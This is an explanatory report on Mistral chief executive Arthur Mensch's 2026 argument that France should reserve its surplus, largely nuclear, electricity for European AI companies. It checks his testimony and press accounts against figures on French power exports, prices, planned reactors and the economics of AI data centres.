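# Mistral's call to reserve French nuclear power for European AI firms

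## What did Mistral ask France to do?

In mid-2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, argued that electricity is one of France's few real advantages in AI. AI systems need a great deal of power, and France produces more than it uses, mostly in nuclear plants, and sells it fairly cheaply. Mensch wants European companies to use that electricity to provide AI services. He thinks France would give its advantage away by selling the power to American technology groups. News reports soon condensed this into a demand that France reserve cheap nuclear power for European AI firms, but his own wording was looser and varied with the occasion.

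### The company and the vocabulary

Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former Meta researchers (Fortune, 2025). The company builds large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, and lets customers download and adapt some of them. It unveiled its newest model, Le Chonk, on 6 October 2026, according to RTL's *Mistral face aux géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

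Mistral also runs models on its own machines and charges for their use. This business has grown since June 2025, when the company presented its infrastructure service, Mistral Compute. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) describes the move into infrastructure as a change of trade, because a laboratory buys computing time, while an infrastructure company must find land, secure electricity and install thousands of processors. Mensch therefore speaks about French power as a prospective large buyer.

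Mistral is large by European standards. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, and it expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that investors valued its American rival Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much. The article also reports that Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mistral was therefore selling computing capacity to an American company in the same month that its warning about selling electricity to Americans made the news. By Mensch's reasoning, the two sales differ because a European company keeps the profit margin on the computing. But the deal makes "European use" of electricity harder to define.

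A data centre is a building full of servers, and AI has greatly increased the power these buildings need. Autorité de la concurrence (2026), France's competition authority, estimates that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and expects their consumption to at least double by 2030. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that own or rent many of these buildings.

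A token is a small unit of data that an AI model reads or produces, such as a few letters of a word or a few pixels of an image. AI companies charge by the token. Mensch gave the example of a Mistral model that costs €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written.

A gigawatt measures the rate at which a plant delivers electricity or a data centre draws it, and a large reactor's output is about one gigawatt. A terawatt-hour measures an amount of electricity, and one gigawatt running all year adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours. People usually describe data centres in gigawatts and a country's yearly production or exports in terawatt-hours.

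France has 57 reactors, which supply more than two-thirds of its electricity, ThePrint reported in February 2025. The state-owned company EDF runs them and sells their output. A separate operator, RTE, runs the high-voltage grid and connects the largest data centres to it. A policy to reserve power for European firms could in principle work through either EDF's sales or RTE's grid connections.

### The request of 12 May

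Mensch had already told Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, that access to "sufficient electricity" was key to competing in AI, according to MLex's *To compete in AI requires energy and data access*. He made the fuller case under oath on 12 May 2026, before a committee of France's lower house, the National Assembly, that was investigating the country's dependence on foreign digital technology. The official record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is the best evidence of what he asked for because it gives his words at length and in order.

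He began by telling the deputies that generative AI transforms energy into intelligence, and that his company turns "electrons into tokens". He argued that people should therefore think of intelligence, like energy, as a resource that a country either produces or imports. If Europe imports it, the money leaves and pays for research elsewhere, and a foreign supplier can cut off access.

Most of his recommendations concerned demand. He said European companies do not yet realise how much AI they will use, and governments should direct more of their own spending to European suppliers so that those suppliers can expect a market. He then turned to infrastructure. He said France is lucky to have surplus electricity, nearly 9 gigawatts on average by his figure, and should keep building more. He estimated that within five years AI will need about one kilowatt per person, which he translated into 40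 gigawatts for France and 400 for Europe. Most importantly, he said, European companies should be the ones using the electricity to produce AI tokens. To build 400 gigawatts, Europe would have to speed up projects, issue permits faster and provide for "une réservation des capacités énergétiques", a reservation of energy capacity.

That last phrase is the firmest request Mensch is on record as making, but it does not name a beneficiary. On its own, it could mean only that France should set power aside for AI projects, whoever owns them, so that they do not wait years for a connection. France already had a procedure of roughly this kind. Bracewell (2025), a law firm, describes a fast track that the energy regulator introduced in May 2025, under which RTE may reserve grid capacity in advance at sites the State has picked for very large consumers. The phrase implies a reservation for European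 firms only when read with the sentence before it, where Mensch says who should do the transforming. That stronger reading is probably right, given how much of the hearing he spent on American firms absorbing European power.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, said that foreign occupants might fill the new data centres and that the power would then be impossible to recover. She asked whether regulation could prevent this. Mensch answered that European law does not currently allow it, but he did not ask for the law to change. He complained instead about the lack of central planning. He said groupings of local councils have a say over sites, the State does not decide which company rents them, and in practice they go to whoever can pay.

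Shortly before, he had been sceptical of using rules to protect against American competitors. He argued that regulation imposes costs only large companies can bear, and that American groups have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape it. He was talking about digital regulation, and a rule on electricity need not work the same way. Still, it is odd that in the same ninety minutes of testimony he called for reserved capacity and said that regulating for defence does not work. The most likely explanation is that he had state planning and public purchasing in mind more than a legal ban on selling power to foreigners.

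Mensch spoke of electricity, surplus and electrons rather than nuclear power specifically, so a reservation limited to nuclear output would be narrower than anything he described. Nuclear energy came up when a deputy, Arnaud Saint-Martin, asked about the environmental effects of a giant data centre planned at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Mensch replied that about 70% of French electricity is nuclear, so its carbon footprint is very low, and that building in France is better for the climate than building in Texas.

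### Why he gives it two years

Mensch gave the deadline when Philippe Latombe, the committee's president, asked which stage of AI development Europe must not miss and what timetable the State should follow. Mensch replied that some companies can afford to turn electricity into AI whatever the level of demand. He said they would do so in the next two years, after which there would be no spare electricity and France would need new power stations. He called the process irreversible.

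The argument depends on how companies pay for data centres. Mensch put the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion over five years. A company with enormous revenue can spend that before it has customers for the result. A smaller company has to borrow, and gets good terms only if it can show who will buy the tokens. Mensch said Mistral already spends substantial sums on sites and would like to spend more, but needs more demand first. European demand is arriving slowly. If spare power goes to whoever can pay soonest, American firms will take most of it, even if European customers would later have preferred a European supplier.

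This also explains why he did not ask only for more public contracts. He told the committee that fixing demand would still leave a supply problem, because once American companies hold the electricity, a European firm with plenty of orders has no power to run its machines. Mistral aims for one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029, a year or so after Mensch's deadline. If he is right about the timing, the spare power will be gone before his company is ready to use it at that scale, and a reservation would keep some available.

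This account of incentives is persuasive, but the two-year figure is weaker. Mensch gave the deputies no list of projects and no estimate of how many gigawatts American firms would take by 2028. Under the fast track that Bracewell describes, a very large site gets its connection in three to four years, so a project that entered the procedure on the day of the hearing would start drawing power in 2029 at the earliest. Projects further along could start sooner. The prediction makes most sense if it means that the surplus could be committed through contracts and connection rights by 2028, though much of the electricity would not yet be in use. The effect on a latecomer would be much the same, but a government could still set conditions on any contract or connection it had not yet granted.

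Press accounts of the hearing focused on the two-year deadline. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* gave Europe two years "to stop losing the AI race". That is broader than the record, in which Mensch tied the two years to electricity and the investment needed to use it. The Luxembourg magazine Paperjam was closer to the record, reporting that his main worry was American companies securing the power first.

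### From the G7 lunch to the headlines

The argument was circulating in France before any world leader heard it. On 11 June, the Journal du Net opinion piece *IA : la bataille de la souveraineté se jouera-t-elle d'abord sur l'électricité ?* (2026) credited Mensch with pointing out that the obstacle is the grid's inability to deliver power where AI needs it, not a shortage of production. That is hard to reconcile with his testimony a month earlier, when he called the French grid good and worried that spare production would run out.

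On 17 June he raised the subject at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, during a working lunch for heads of government and technology executives. Chan (2026) reported that morning, in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, that the lunch's official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen attended, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dependence on American technology was a pressing concern because five days earlier the US government had cut off Europeans' access to Anthropic's latest models.

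There is no public record of what Mensch said at the lunch. The organisers kept the press out, and Axios' *New global order*, which confirmed parts of what the leaders of the three big American laboratories said, includes none of his remarks. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), the first report of his views, quoted him from a phone call after the lunch. It quoted him on the interdependence of supply chains and the danger of letting American companies own the standards for AI, but not on electricity.

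Mensch's remarks on power appeared nearly four weeks later. Writing for Politico, Marzolf and Herrero (2026), in *France’s edge in AI race is cheap energy*, paraphrased him as saying at the lunch that Europe risks losing the advantage of its low-cost electricity unless it develops a system to direct that electricity into its own language models. They quoted him directly from a phone call after the lunch, in which he called electricity "the primary substrate" and said that "you have to control the infrastructure". Politico's sister publication E&E News carried the article on 14 July, but the original was already out by 13 July, when the technology site The Next Web summarised it.

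Mensch's best-known line is in that summary, The Next Web's *France thinks cheap power is its AI edge*. He says France can sell its power to Americans, who will resell it as AI at ten times the price, "or you transform it yourself". He clearly prefers the second option, but the line contains no request to a government. It could fit a legal quota, a quiet preference in EDF's dealings, or just European companies bidding harder. The Next Web attributes the idea of ring-fencing a share of the electricity to French officials.

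Within two days the trade press was reporting the choice as a policy proposal. The headline of Chang (2026), *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*, uses the strong verb "reserve". The article, on the website of the Taipei trade publication DIGITIMES, opens with the milder claim that France "should prioritize" low-cost nuclear electricity for domestic and European AI companies. A priority gives European firms first access and leaves the remaining power to others, whereas a reservation keeps power back even when no European firm is ready to use it. The headline is fair to Mensch's testimony in May, when he spoke of a reservation, but it goes further than his published remarks from June.

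### What Mistral has put in writing

Mistral AI has also published a policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, which is undated but cites statistics from December 2025. None of its 22 numbered proposals is about electricity. They cover subjects from visas to copyright, and most include eligibility rules, a funding model or a list of features.

In the introduction to the paper's infrastructure chapter, the company proposes standards for AI data centres: a minimum density of computing power, energy efficiency, and European ownership and control. It wants governments to build these standards into public funding, procurement and "energy allocation strategies". A few paragraphs later, it asks them to give dense AI data centres priority in energy planning and to speed up permits and grid connections. The request for priority does not mention who owns the data centres. Only the standards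 do, so the proposal to include them in energy allocation is the closest the paper comes to asking governments to reserve power for European firms.

The paper is more exact about what makes a company European. Mistral AI proposes a preference for European companies in public purchasing, and a bidder would have to pass three tests to qualify. It must have its seat in the EU, it must be controlled by EU nationals or by companies that themselves qualify, with no outsider holding decisive influence, and a material part of its staff, research or production must be in the EU. A French subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon would fail the second test however many people it employed in France. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, made the same argument to the deputies in May about which cloud services should count as sovereign, saying that a legal entity "vaguely established" in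 a country is not enough.

Mistral has not said that the same definition should apply to access to electricity. It has also not specified how many gigawatts a reservation would cover, how long the power would be held for a European buyer, what that buyer would pay, or whether EDF or RTE would apply the rule. Mistral appears to have published nothing since July that settles these points.

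## How much spare nuclear power does France have, and how cheap is it?

France's annual electricity surplus is slightly larger than Mensch claimed. In 2025 the country exported a record 92.3 TWh more than it imported, an average of 10.5 GW over the year. It is harder to supply a data centre with some of that power every hour of the year, at a price that stays low after it starts buying.

### The surplus in figures

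French reactors produced 373 TWh in 2025, their best year since 2019, according to Quartr's *Electricité de France (ECIFY) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Nuclear power made up 68% of the electricity France generated that year, according to RTE figures cited in RFI's *France to build eight more nuclear reactors, as Macron eyes AI race* (2026). These figures imply total generation of about 550 TWh. Net exports took about one-sixth of that, leaving roughly 455 TWh for French use, including grid losses.

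France's surplus comes from its power system as a whole, so strictly speaking it is not spare nuclear power. The reactors produced some 80 TWh less than France used, and France had a surplus only because dams, wind turbines, solar panels and a few gas plants added their output. "Nuclear" is still a fair description of the whole system. But electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can tell which plant supplied the exports, and a reservation limited to nuclear output would have to work through EDF's contracts.

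Mensch gave two figures for the surplus on 12 May. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he first spoke of nearly 9 GW on average, and later said that France "has" 90 TWh of electricity a year. The second figure must mean the surplus, because France produces about six times as much. Ninety terawatt-hours a year is 10.3 GW on average, while 9 GW running all year is 79 TWh, so the two figures differ by more than an average French reactor delivers in a year. The larger figure is close to France's net exports in 2024, which Enerdata's *France exported a record level of electricity in 2024* puts at 89 TWh, against a previous record of 76 TWh in 2002.

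| | TWh a year | Average GW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear output, 2025 | 373 | 42.6 | Quartr |
| Net exports, 2025 | 92.3 | 10.5 | Quartr |
| Net exports, 2024 | 89 | 10.1 | Enerdata |
| Net exports, 2002 | 76 | 8.7 | Enerdata |
| Mensch's yearly figure | 90 | 10.3 | Assemblée nationale |
| Mensch's average figure | 79 | 9 | Assemblée nationale |

### Where the surplus came from

France had no surplus in 2022. EDF had shut many reactors to find and repair pipe cracks caused by stress corrosion, and a drought cut hydroelectric output. Nuclear production fell to 279 TWh, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in four decades. In 2025 the reactors produced 94 TWh more than in 2022, about the size of today's whole surplus. EDF built its reactors to a few standard designs, so a flaw in one can require inspections at many. Another year like 2022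 could eliminate the surplus Mensch wants Europeans to use.

The other half of the explanation is stagnant demand, as Joël Bruneau, a deputy, and Patrick Chaize, a senator, told Parliament's science and technology office in November 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Examen du rapport sur les aspects technologiques de l'évolution du mix énergétique*, 2025). France consumed a little under 450 TWh in 2024, the same as twenty years earlier. The scenarios behind French energy policy were based on growing demand, but consumption stagnated while the reactors recovered and solar capacity grew by about 5 GW a year.

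Bruneau compared those 5 GW to nearly five reactors, a comparison that holds at noon on a sunny day. Over a year, a French solar panel produces about 14% of what it would at constant full power, so a year's new panels add about 6 TWh, close to what one reactor delivered on average in 2025. Solar power has added less to the yearly surplus than the nuclear recovery has, but it has done a lot to concentrate that surplus in the middle of the day.

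The two rapporteurs regard the surplus as a problem. When midday production exceeds demand, the market price drops below zero, but the State still has to honour the prices it guaranteed to solar and wind producers. Jean-Luc Fugit, another deputy on the office, was more positive, pointing out that the 89 TWh exported in 2024 earned €5 billion and that more than 95% of it was low-carbon, which helped neighbouring countries cut their emissions.

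Both views are right for different hours of the year, and the difference matters to Mensch's case. A large new customer helps EDF at midday in May by taking power that is nearly worthless. On a windless night in January, that customer competes with German and Italian buyers who will pay high prices.

### Why an average of 10 GW is less than it sounds

A data centre that rents out computing power draws about the same amount of power around the clock, while French demand varies with the weather. Many French homes have electric heating, and each degree the temperature falls in winter adds roughly 2 GW to demand. Enerdata reports that France was a net exporter 98% of the time in 2024, which was a very good year. It was a net importer for the other 175 hours or so. Many other hours must have had a surplus of only a gigawatt or two, and a new customer with a constant draw would make France a net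 importer in some of those too.

The French fleet can deliver about 63 GW when every reactor is running, but it averaged 42.6 GW in 2025. Refuelling, maintenance and faults account for most of the gap. EDF tries to schedule long stoppages for the warmer months so that more capacity is available in the colder months, when French households need it most. Spare capacity in one season can't be used in another.

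The rest of the gap supports Mensch's case, because it comes from EDF turning reactors down when demand is low or solar output is high. This has recently reduced production by around 30 TWh a year, which the export figures don't include because the power was never generated. A steady customer would let EDF run its reactors closer to full power, which should also reduce the wear that EDF has been studying. Bruneau told the office that frequent changes of output might age some components early. Chaize cited an estimate by France's High Commissioner for atomic energy that the fleet cannot go below about 20% of its full power. Past that point, the grid operator has to switch off solar panels, because reactors that are shut down completely cannot restart in time for the evening peak. France therefore has more power to offer at some hours than its exports suggest, but mostly when power is already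 easy to get.

Developers, including the Japanese group SoftBank, now plan French sites measured in gigawatts. A site drawing 5 GW all year would use 43.8 TWh, or 49% of Mensch's 90 TWh and 47% of the 2025 surplus. The average French reactor delivered only about three-quarters of a gigawatt over 2025, so the site would take the average output of nearly seven reactors. Two such sites would use almost as much power in a year as the entire surplus. They would leave some of the surplus unused in summer and exceed it on winter evenings unless their owners agreed to cut their draw when electricity was scarce. AI companies can do that more easily for some work, such as training a model, than for answering customers.

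France already sells its surplus power abroad, and by Fugit's figures it earned about €56 per megawatt-hour exported in 2024. A megawatt-hour is a millionth of a terawatt-hour and the usual unit for electricity prices. If a data centre in France pays as much as the foreign buyer would have, EDF loses nothing, and France gains the jobs, taxes and profit the data centre brings. Neighbouring countries lose low-carbon power and will probably burn more gas to replace it. If EDF sold the power below the market price, each euro of discount per megawatt-hour would cost it about €44 million a year on a 5 GW site.

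Bruneau also wanted to preserve the reciprocal arrangement between France and its neighbours. The cables that carry French exports kept France supplied in 2022. If France committed its whole surplus to data centres, it would rely on its neighbours more often, in the cold and windless weeks when they have the least power to spare.

### Cheap compared with what?

The average price on the French spot market, where traders buy power for the next day, was €58 per megawatt-hour in 2024, according to Enerdata. Germany's average was a little under €80, and Britain's was higher still. The gap with Germany widened in 2025. A difference of €20 per megawatt-hour comes to almost €900 million a year for the 5 GW site, which gives it a real cost advantage over a rival in Frankfurt or London.

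French power has no price advantage over American power. Thanks to cheap natural gas, wholesale prices at most large American trading hubs averaged between $30 and $45 per megawatt-hour in 2024. Prices have risen since, partly because of data centres, but American companies come to France for electricity that is available soon, low in carbon and close to European customers, rather than to save money on power. Mensch made a similar point when he told the deputies that the United States is using up its electricity for AI. His argument would be more exact if he called French power plentiful, and cheap only by European standards.

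French prices also depend on the surplus itself. In each hour the market price roughly follows the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, which is low when nuclear, hydro and solar output cover French demand with plenty left over. France exports the surplus, but once the cables to its neighbours are full, the French price falls below the German one. If several gigawatts of constant demand were added in France, the cables would fill less often and French prices would move towards those of its neighbours, for households and factories as well as for the data centre. A buyer that takes half the surplus therefore can't count on keeping the earlier price unless it has fixed that price by contract.

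Until the end of 2025, many buyers had a partial guarantee of that kind. Under a scheme called ARENH (the French acronym for "regulated access to historic nuclear electricity"), which began in 2011, EDF had to sell up to 100 TWh of its nuclear output a year to competing suppliers. The price from 2012 was €42 per megawatt-hour, and suppliers passed the benefit on to their customers. The amount each supplier could claim depended on how much electricity its customers used when national demand was low, which favoured constant users such as chemical works and data centres. Foreign-owned customers, such as an American cloud company with servers near Paris, could benefit on the same terms as French ones.

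EDF disliked the arrangement, with some reason. The energy regulator put the full cost of running the existing reactors at around €60 per megawatt-hour, well above the price EDF had to accept. Suppliers could also take the regulated power when the market was more expensive and buy elsewhere when it was cheaper, so EDF bore losses whether market prices were high or low.

ARENH expired on 31 December 2025, and no fixed price replaced it. EDF now sells all its nuclear output on the market or through contracts it negotiates. If its average nuclear revenue rises above a set threshold, the State takes part of the excess and returns it to consumers through their bills. The threshold is well above 2025 market prices, so the scheme works as insurance against another crisis like 2022 but gives no discount in an ordinary year.

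Nobody in France now has a right to nuclear power at a price set by law, so an AI company that wants certainty has to negotiate with EDF, as any large customer would, typically for a long-term nuclear contract. EDF has little reason to offer low prices. Quartr reports that EDF's operating earnings fell from €36.5 billion in 2024 to €29.3 billion in 2025, mainly because of lower market prices and some one-off items, and that it still had net debt of €51.5 billion. The State owns all of EDF and needs it to help pay for new reactors. If the government gave Mistral cheap electricity, EDF would bear the cost.

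### How much power will AI need?

Mensch forecasts demand of one kilowatt per person within five years, and 40 GW for France. A 40 GW load running all year would use 350 TWh, nearly the entire output of the French nuclear fleet. The present surplus would cover about a quarter of that.

According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he bases the figure on AI spending. Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll, and he expects the rest of Europe to reach that level in three to four years. He takes this to mean about €10,000 a year per person, enough to rent half of one of the specialised chips that run AI models. A whole chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need about two kilowatts, so half a chip needs about one.

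The 40 GW he gave for France doesn't match either of the ratios he used. One kilowatt per person, in a country of about 69 million people, would be 69 GW, more electricity than France now generates. Later in the hearing he spoke of one kilowatt per employee, which would be about 30 GW, since around 30 million people in France are in work.

The gap between his spending forecast and his power forecast is larger. He put 10% of Europe's payroll at about 1 trillion a year and said a gigawatt of AI capacity can bring in about 20 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, 1 trillion would pay for 50 GW across Europe. At his other rate, €10,000 per kilowatt, it would pay for 100 GW. The power forecast he gave the deputies was 400 GW. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so its share by population of the two lower totals would be about 8 to 15 GW.

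Today's surplus falls within that range, and he would have done better to cite the range than the number he chose. If France needs 40 GW for AI, how fast it can build power stations matters most, and the present surplus matters much less. If it needs 10 GW, the surplus could cover most of the demand, so who gets it matters a great deal.

RTE's forecasts are far lower than any of these. In its 2023 long-term outlook, RTE expected all French data centres together to use between 23 and 28 TWh in 2035, up from about 10 TWh, which is around 3 GW on average. Mensch's 40 GW is more than twelve times as much, and he expects it four years earlier. RTE made its estimate before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and the large projects that followed, so it is probably too low. But reaching 40 GW by 2031 would mean adding 8 GW of AI capacity every year, starting now. At Mensch's price of $50 billion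 per gigawatt, that would cost $2 trillion in total, and his company hopes to have only one gigawatt by 2029. Demand in 2031 is likely to be closer to RTE's figure than to his, because nobody can build 40 GW in time.

### New reactors will come too late for this contest

Emmanuel Macron has tied new nuclear plants to AI. On 1 December 2026 he said he would announce eight more large reactors "in a few days", hoping to make nuclear electricity one of France's assets in the AI race, according to Boursorama's *EPR : Macron va annoncer "dans quelques jours" huit nouveaux réacteurs* (2026). They would add to the six he announced in 2022. In the same interview, with Politico, he called energy "clearly one of the bottlenecks in the AI race", according to RFI. He gave no cost, sites or timetable. He was due to formally confirm the plan on 8 December, which would bring the programme to 14 reactors,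 according to Euronews' *Macron to confirm eight new reactors amid debate over France's nuclear revival* (2026).

The first six reactors, of a design called EPR2, should produce about 1.65 GW each. Together they would add some 10 GW, about as much as today's surplus. Fourteen reactors of similar size would add about 23 GW, still less than the 40 GW that Mensch expects AI alone to need. The first two are due to start in 2038, but he thinks the present surplus will be gone by 2028. EDF's record suggests they could start even later. It began building Flamanville 3, France's only reactor of the previous EPR design, in 2007, and the plant reached full power in 2025.

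Electricity from the new reactors will not be especially cheap. RFI puts the cost of building the first six at more than €70 billion. The government plans to guarantee EDF a price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour in 2024 money. The spot price that year was little more than half that. The European Commission is examining the guarantee as possible state aid. French nuclear power is inexpensive today because EDF built most of the existing reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and has long since recovered much of their cost. EDF hopes that building a longer series of identical reactors will make each one cheaper, which is one reason it wants the extra eight.

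Some of the new plants will also have to replace old ones. Most of the present fleet will be more than fifty years old when the first EPR2 starts. Reactors are now cleared to keep running for ten years at a time, after a safety review. Chaize told the science office that ten years is too short for planning, and he wanted EDF and the government to set out the fleet's future in twenty-year blocks. Until they do, it is impossible to say how much of the 23 GW would be extra.

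The politics are also unsettled. RFI reports that all the main candidates in the 2027 presidential election except Jean-Luc Mélenchon support new reactors, but the Republicans and the National Rally are reluctant to commit to more than the six EDF reactors already planned. Raphaël Glucksmann, on the centre-left, first wants to know more about costs and construction times. Macron's successor will decide whether most of the eight get built.

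Before 2038, France can add solar panels and wind turbines, store more midday power for the evening, and get more electricity from its existing reactors. These measures could add some tens of terawatt-hours to the surplus, but they cannot double it in time for companies choosing sites today.

### Who else has a claim on the power

France's energy policy was already to use this electricity in place of fossil fuels. Fugit reminded his colleagues that France consumed about 1,500 TWh of energy of all kinds in 2023 and that 60% of it came from fossil fuels. That is 900 TWh, nearly ten times the electricity surplus. An electric car or a heat pump needs perhaps a third of the energy of the engine or boiler it replaces, so 90 TWh could displace up to 270 TWh of fuel in transport and heating. The first recommendation in the report that Bruneau and Chaize presented was for the government to prioritize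 this switch. They warned that without it, France risks leaving new power plants underused or even worthless.

Industry has a particular interest in long contracts. A glassmaker, for example, melts sand at about 1,500°C, mostly with gas, in a furnace that runs without stopping for ten to fifteen years. It can switch to electricity only when it rebuilds the furnace, and will do so only if it can count on a stable and competitive supply for the next decade or more. Bruneau and Chaize therefore asked for a lasting contractual framework between the State, EDF and the industrial sectors. This would give industry much the same security that an AI company wants.

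These other users have been slow to come forward so far, which is the best argument for letting data centres have the power. Consumption has been flat for years. EDF has electricity to sell now, and a data centre built by 2029 would pay for it long before most households have replaced their boilers. The objection is that the power would still be committed when other users needed it. Mensch told the deputies to expect AI to cause "conflits d'usage", with too little electricity to meet everyone's demand and prices rising as a result. A glassmaker rebuilding its furnace in 2035 would face the same shortage whether Mistral or an American company had taken the power.

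## How much of the value of AI comes from its electricity?

Very little of the value of AI comes from its electricity. On the figures Mensch gave the deputies in May, electricity at recent French prices would cost an AI company about 3% of what its customers pay. American firms would therefore resell French power at more than thirty times its price, and the "10 times more expensively" that The Next Web quoted in July is too low. But the higher multiple does not mean a higher profit, because much of the difference pays for chips, which American and French operators both buy from the American company Nvidia.

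### One gigawatt, by Mensch's figures

Chatelain, the rapporteur, asked Mensch at the hearing what it costs to produce a token. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Mensch preferred to answer in units of power, because Mistral plans its financing that way. He said that 1 GW of AI capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or about $10 billion a year, and that an operator of roughly that size can then earn about $20 billion a year from AI services. That leaves a gross margin of about 50%, which has to pay for research and for training the next models.

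He also said that electricity makes up about 10% of the total cost of turning electricity into tokens, and concluded that if Europe only supplies the energy, 90% of the value will go elsewhere. This mistakes a share of the cost for a share of the value, and correcting it strengthens his argument. A tenth of the yearly cost is $1 billion, but customers pay $20 billion, so electricity would be 5% of the value and 95% would go elsewhere.

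The "10 times" probably has the same origin. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, the service costs ten times as much to provide as its electricity. But in his model American firms would sell the service for double its cost, so he should have said twenty. Chang avoided the problem by writing only of "far higher prices".

### The bill at French prices

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. EDF does not publish what individual customers pay under its long contracts, so this estimate uses the average French spot price for 2024, €58 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the yearly bill is €508 million, or about $590 million at the exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro used in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026). Electricity is therefore 6% of the yearly cost in Mensch's model and 3% of the revenue.

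| Price per MWh | Where the price comes from | Yearly bill for 1 GW | Share of $10bn cost | Revenue as a multiple of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €42 | Regulated price until the end of 2025 | $0.42bn | 4% | 47 |
| €58 | Average spot price, 2024 | $0.59bn | 6% | 34 |
| €70 | Long-run average the State and EDF aimed for in 2023 | $0.71bn | 7% | 28 |
| €100 | Highest price guarantee planned for the new reactors | $1.01bn | 10% | 20 |
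| €198 | Price at which "10 times" would be true | $2.00bn | 20% | 10 |

Mensch's 10% share of cost is thus about right for power from reactors that France has not yet built, but too high for power from its existing reactors. His factor of ten holds only at a price that the French spot market has averaged over a full year just once, in the crisis of 2022. Grid charges and taxes would have to more than triple the bill to bring the multiple down to ten.

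Cooling also adds to the electricity bill. *IA, centres de données et énergie* (de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard, 2025), a study for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, reports that the average French data centre draws 1.77 units of electricity for every unit its computers use. The most modern sites need about 1.2. If Mensch's gigawatt covers only the computers, a modern site would pay around $700 million a year for electricity and the multiple would fall to 28. At the French average, the bill would reach Mensch's 10% of cost, but nobody spending $50 billion on a new site would accept that much waste.

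Mensch also gave the deputies an example for a single user. He said a customer who pays €10,000 a year, or about €30 a day, rents roughly one kilowatt of computing, which produces 10 million tokens a day. Running one kilowatt for a day uses 24 kilowatt-hours, which cost about €1.40 at the 2024 spot price. The customer pays about twenty times that. This ratio is lower than 34 because the example implies revenue of only €10 billion a year per gigawatt, about half the figure in his main model.

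### What a gigawatt costs to build

Most published figures are far below $50 billion per gigawatt. De Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard cite a 2024 estimate of $100 billion for the 5 GW data centres that OpenAI wanted the American government to support, or $20 billion per gigawatt. Chang reports that investors at the 2026 Choose France summit pledged more than €110 billion for about 10 GW, or about €11 billion per gigawatt. Digital Watch's *Power connection delays could slow France’s AI growth* puts a 1 GW project by the British company Fluidstack at $10 billion.

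The most likely explanation is that the lower sums leave out most of the chips. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reports that Fluidstack planned to install about 500,000 chips in its first phase. That matches Mensch's two kilowatts per chip, but $10 billion would leave only $20,000 for each chip and its share of the building, land and cooling. Based on the figures in Ecostylia's *$830 million, 13,800 Nvidia chips, 44 megawatts*, Mistral borrowed three times as much per chip for its site near Paris, and a loan seldom covers the whole cost. A developer that provides the building and leaves the tenant to supply the machines can truthfully announce a much smaller investment than Mensch described.

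Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told financial analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity, including the machines, costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Huang has an interest in making the market look large, but he knows what his customers pay. Mensch's $50 billion is reasonable for a complete site.

If a complete site cost only $20 billion, electricity would rise to about 13% of the yearly cost, but the resale multiple would stay at 34 because it depends only on the price of power and what customers pay for the AI. The $20 billion of revenue is therefore the doubtful figure. Mensch told the deputies that a company investing $50 billion must be able to leave with $100 billion and must create $200 billion of value for its customers. He said the industry had not completely ("pas complètement") reached that balance. He added that companies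 spend ahead of demand because they can raise prices once they have captured the market.

At the 2024 power price, revenue of ten times the cost of electricity would be about $5.9 billion a year per gigawatt. An operator with yearly costs of $10 billion per gigawatt would lose about $4.1 billion. American firms that use French electricity to sell AI services at only ten times the price of the power will therefore lose money unless power becomes much more expensive or the machines much cheaper.

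### From "trilliards" to a trade deficit

Mensch scaled this model up to the whole of Europe and gave inconsistent totals. Part of the confusion comes from the word "trilliard", which in French means a one followed by 21 zeros. Mensch used both it and "trillion" to mean a thousand billion, which English speakers call a trillion. This is clear from the arithmetic, since 400 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt is $20 trillion, which he called "20 trilliards" at one point and "20 trillions" at another. Paperjam, in its English report on the hearing, translated one of his amounts as "€20trn" and another as "€1 sextillion". Sextillion is the dictionary equivalent of trilliard, but it makes Europe's future AI spending a billion times larger than Mensch intended.

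His figures for that spending range from 1 trillion to 8 trillion a year. He gets the highest by multiplying 400 GW by $20 billion of revenue per gigawatt. He also told Chatelain that 400 million Europeans at €10,000 each comes to 8 trillion, but the correct total is €4 trillion. The two results differ mainly because €10,000 per person, at one kilowatt each, is €10 billion per gigawatt, about half of what he assumed in the first calculation.

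Even €4 trillion is too high, because it counts children and pensioners as people who use AI at work. About 200 million people in the EU have jobs, so €10,000 per worker comes to €2 trillion. That total still assumes that every worker has the AI budget of a Mistral engineer. If AI spending is 10% of payroll, €10,000 per worker implies an average employment cost of €100,000, more than twice the European average.

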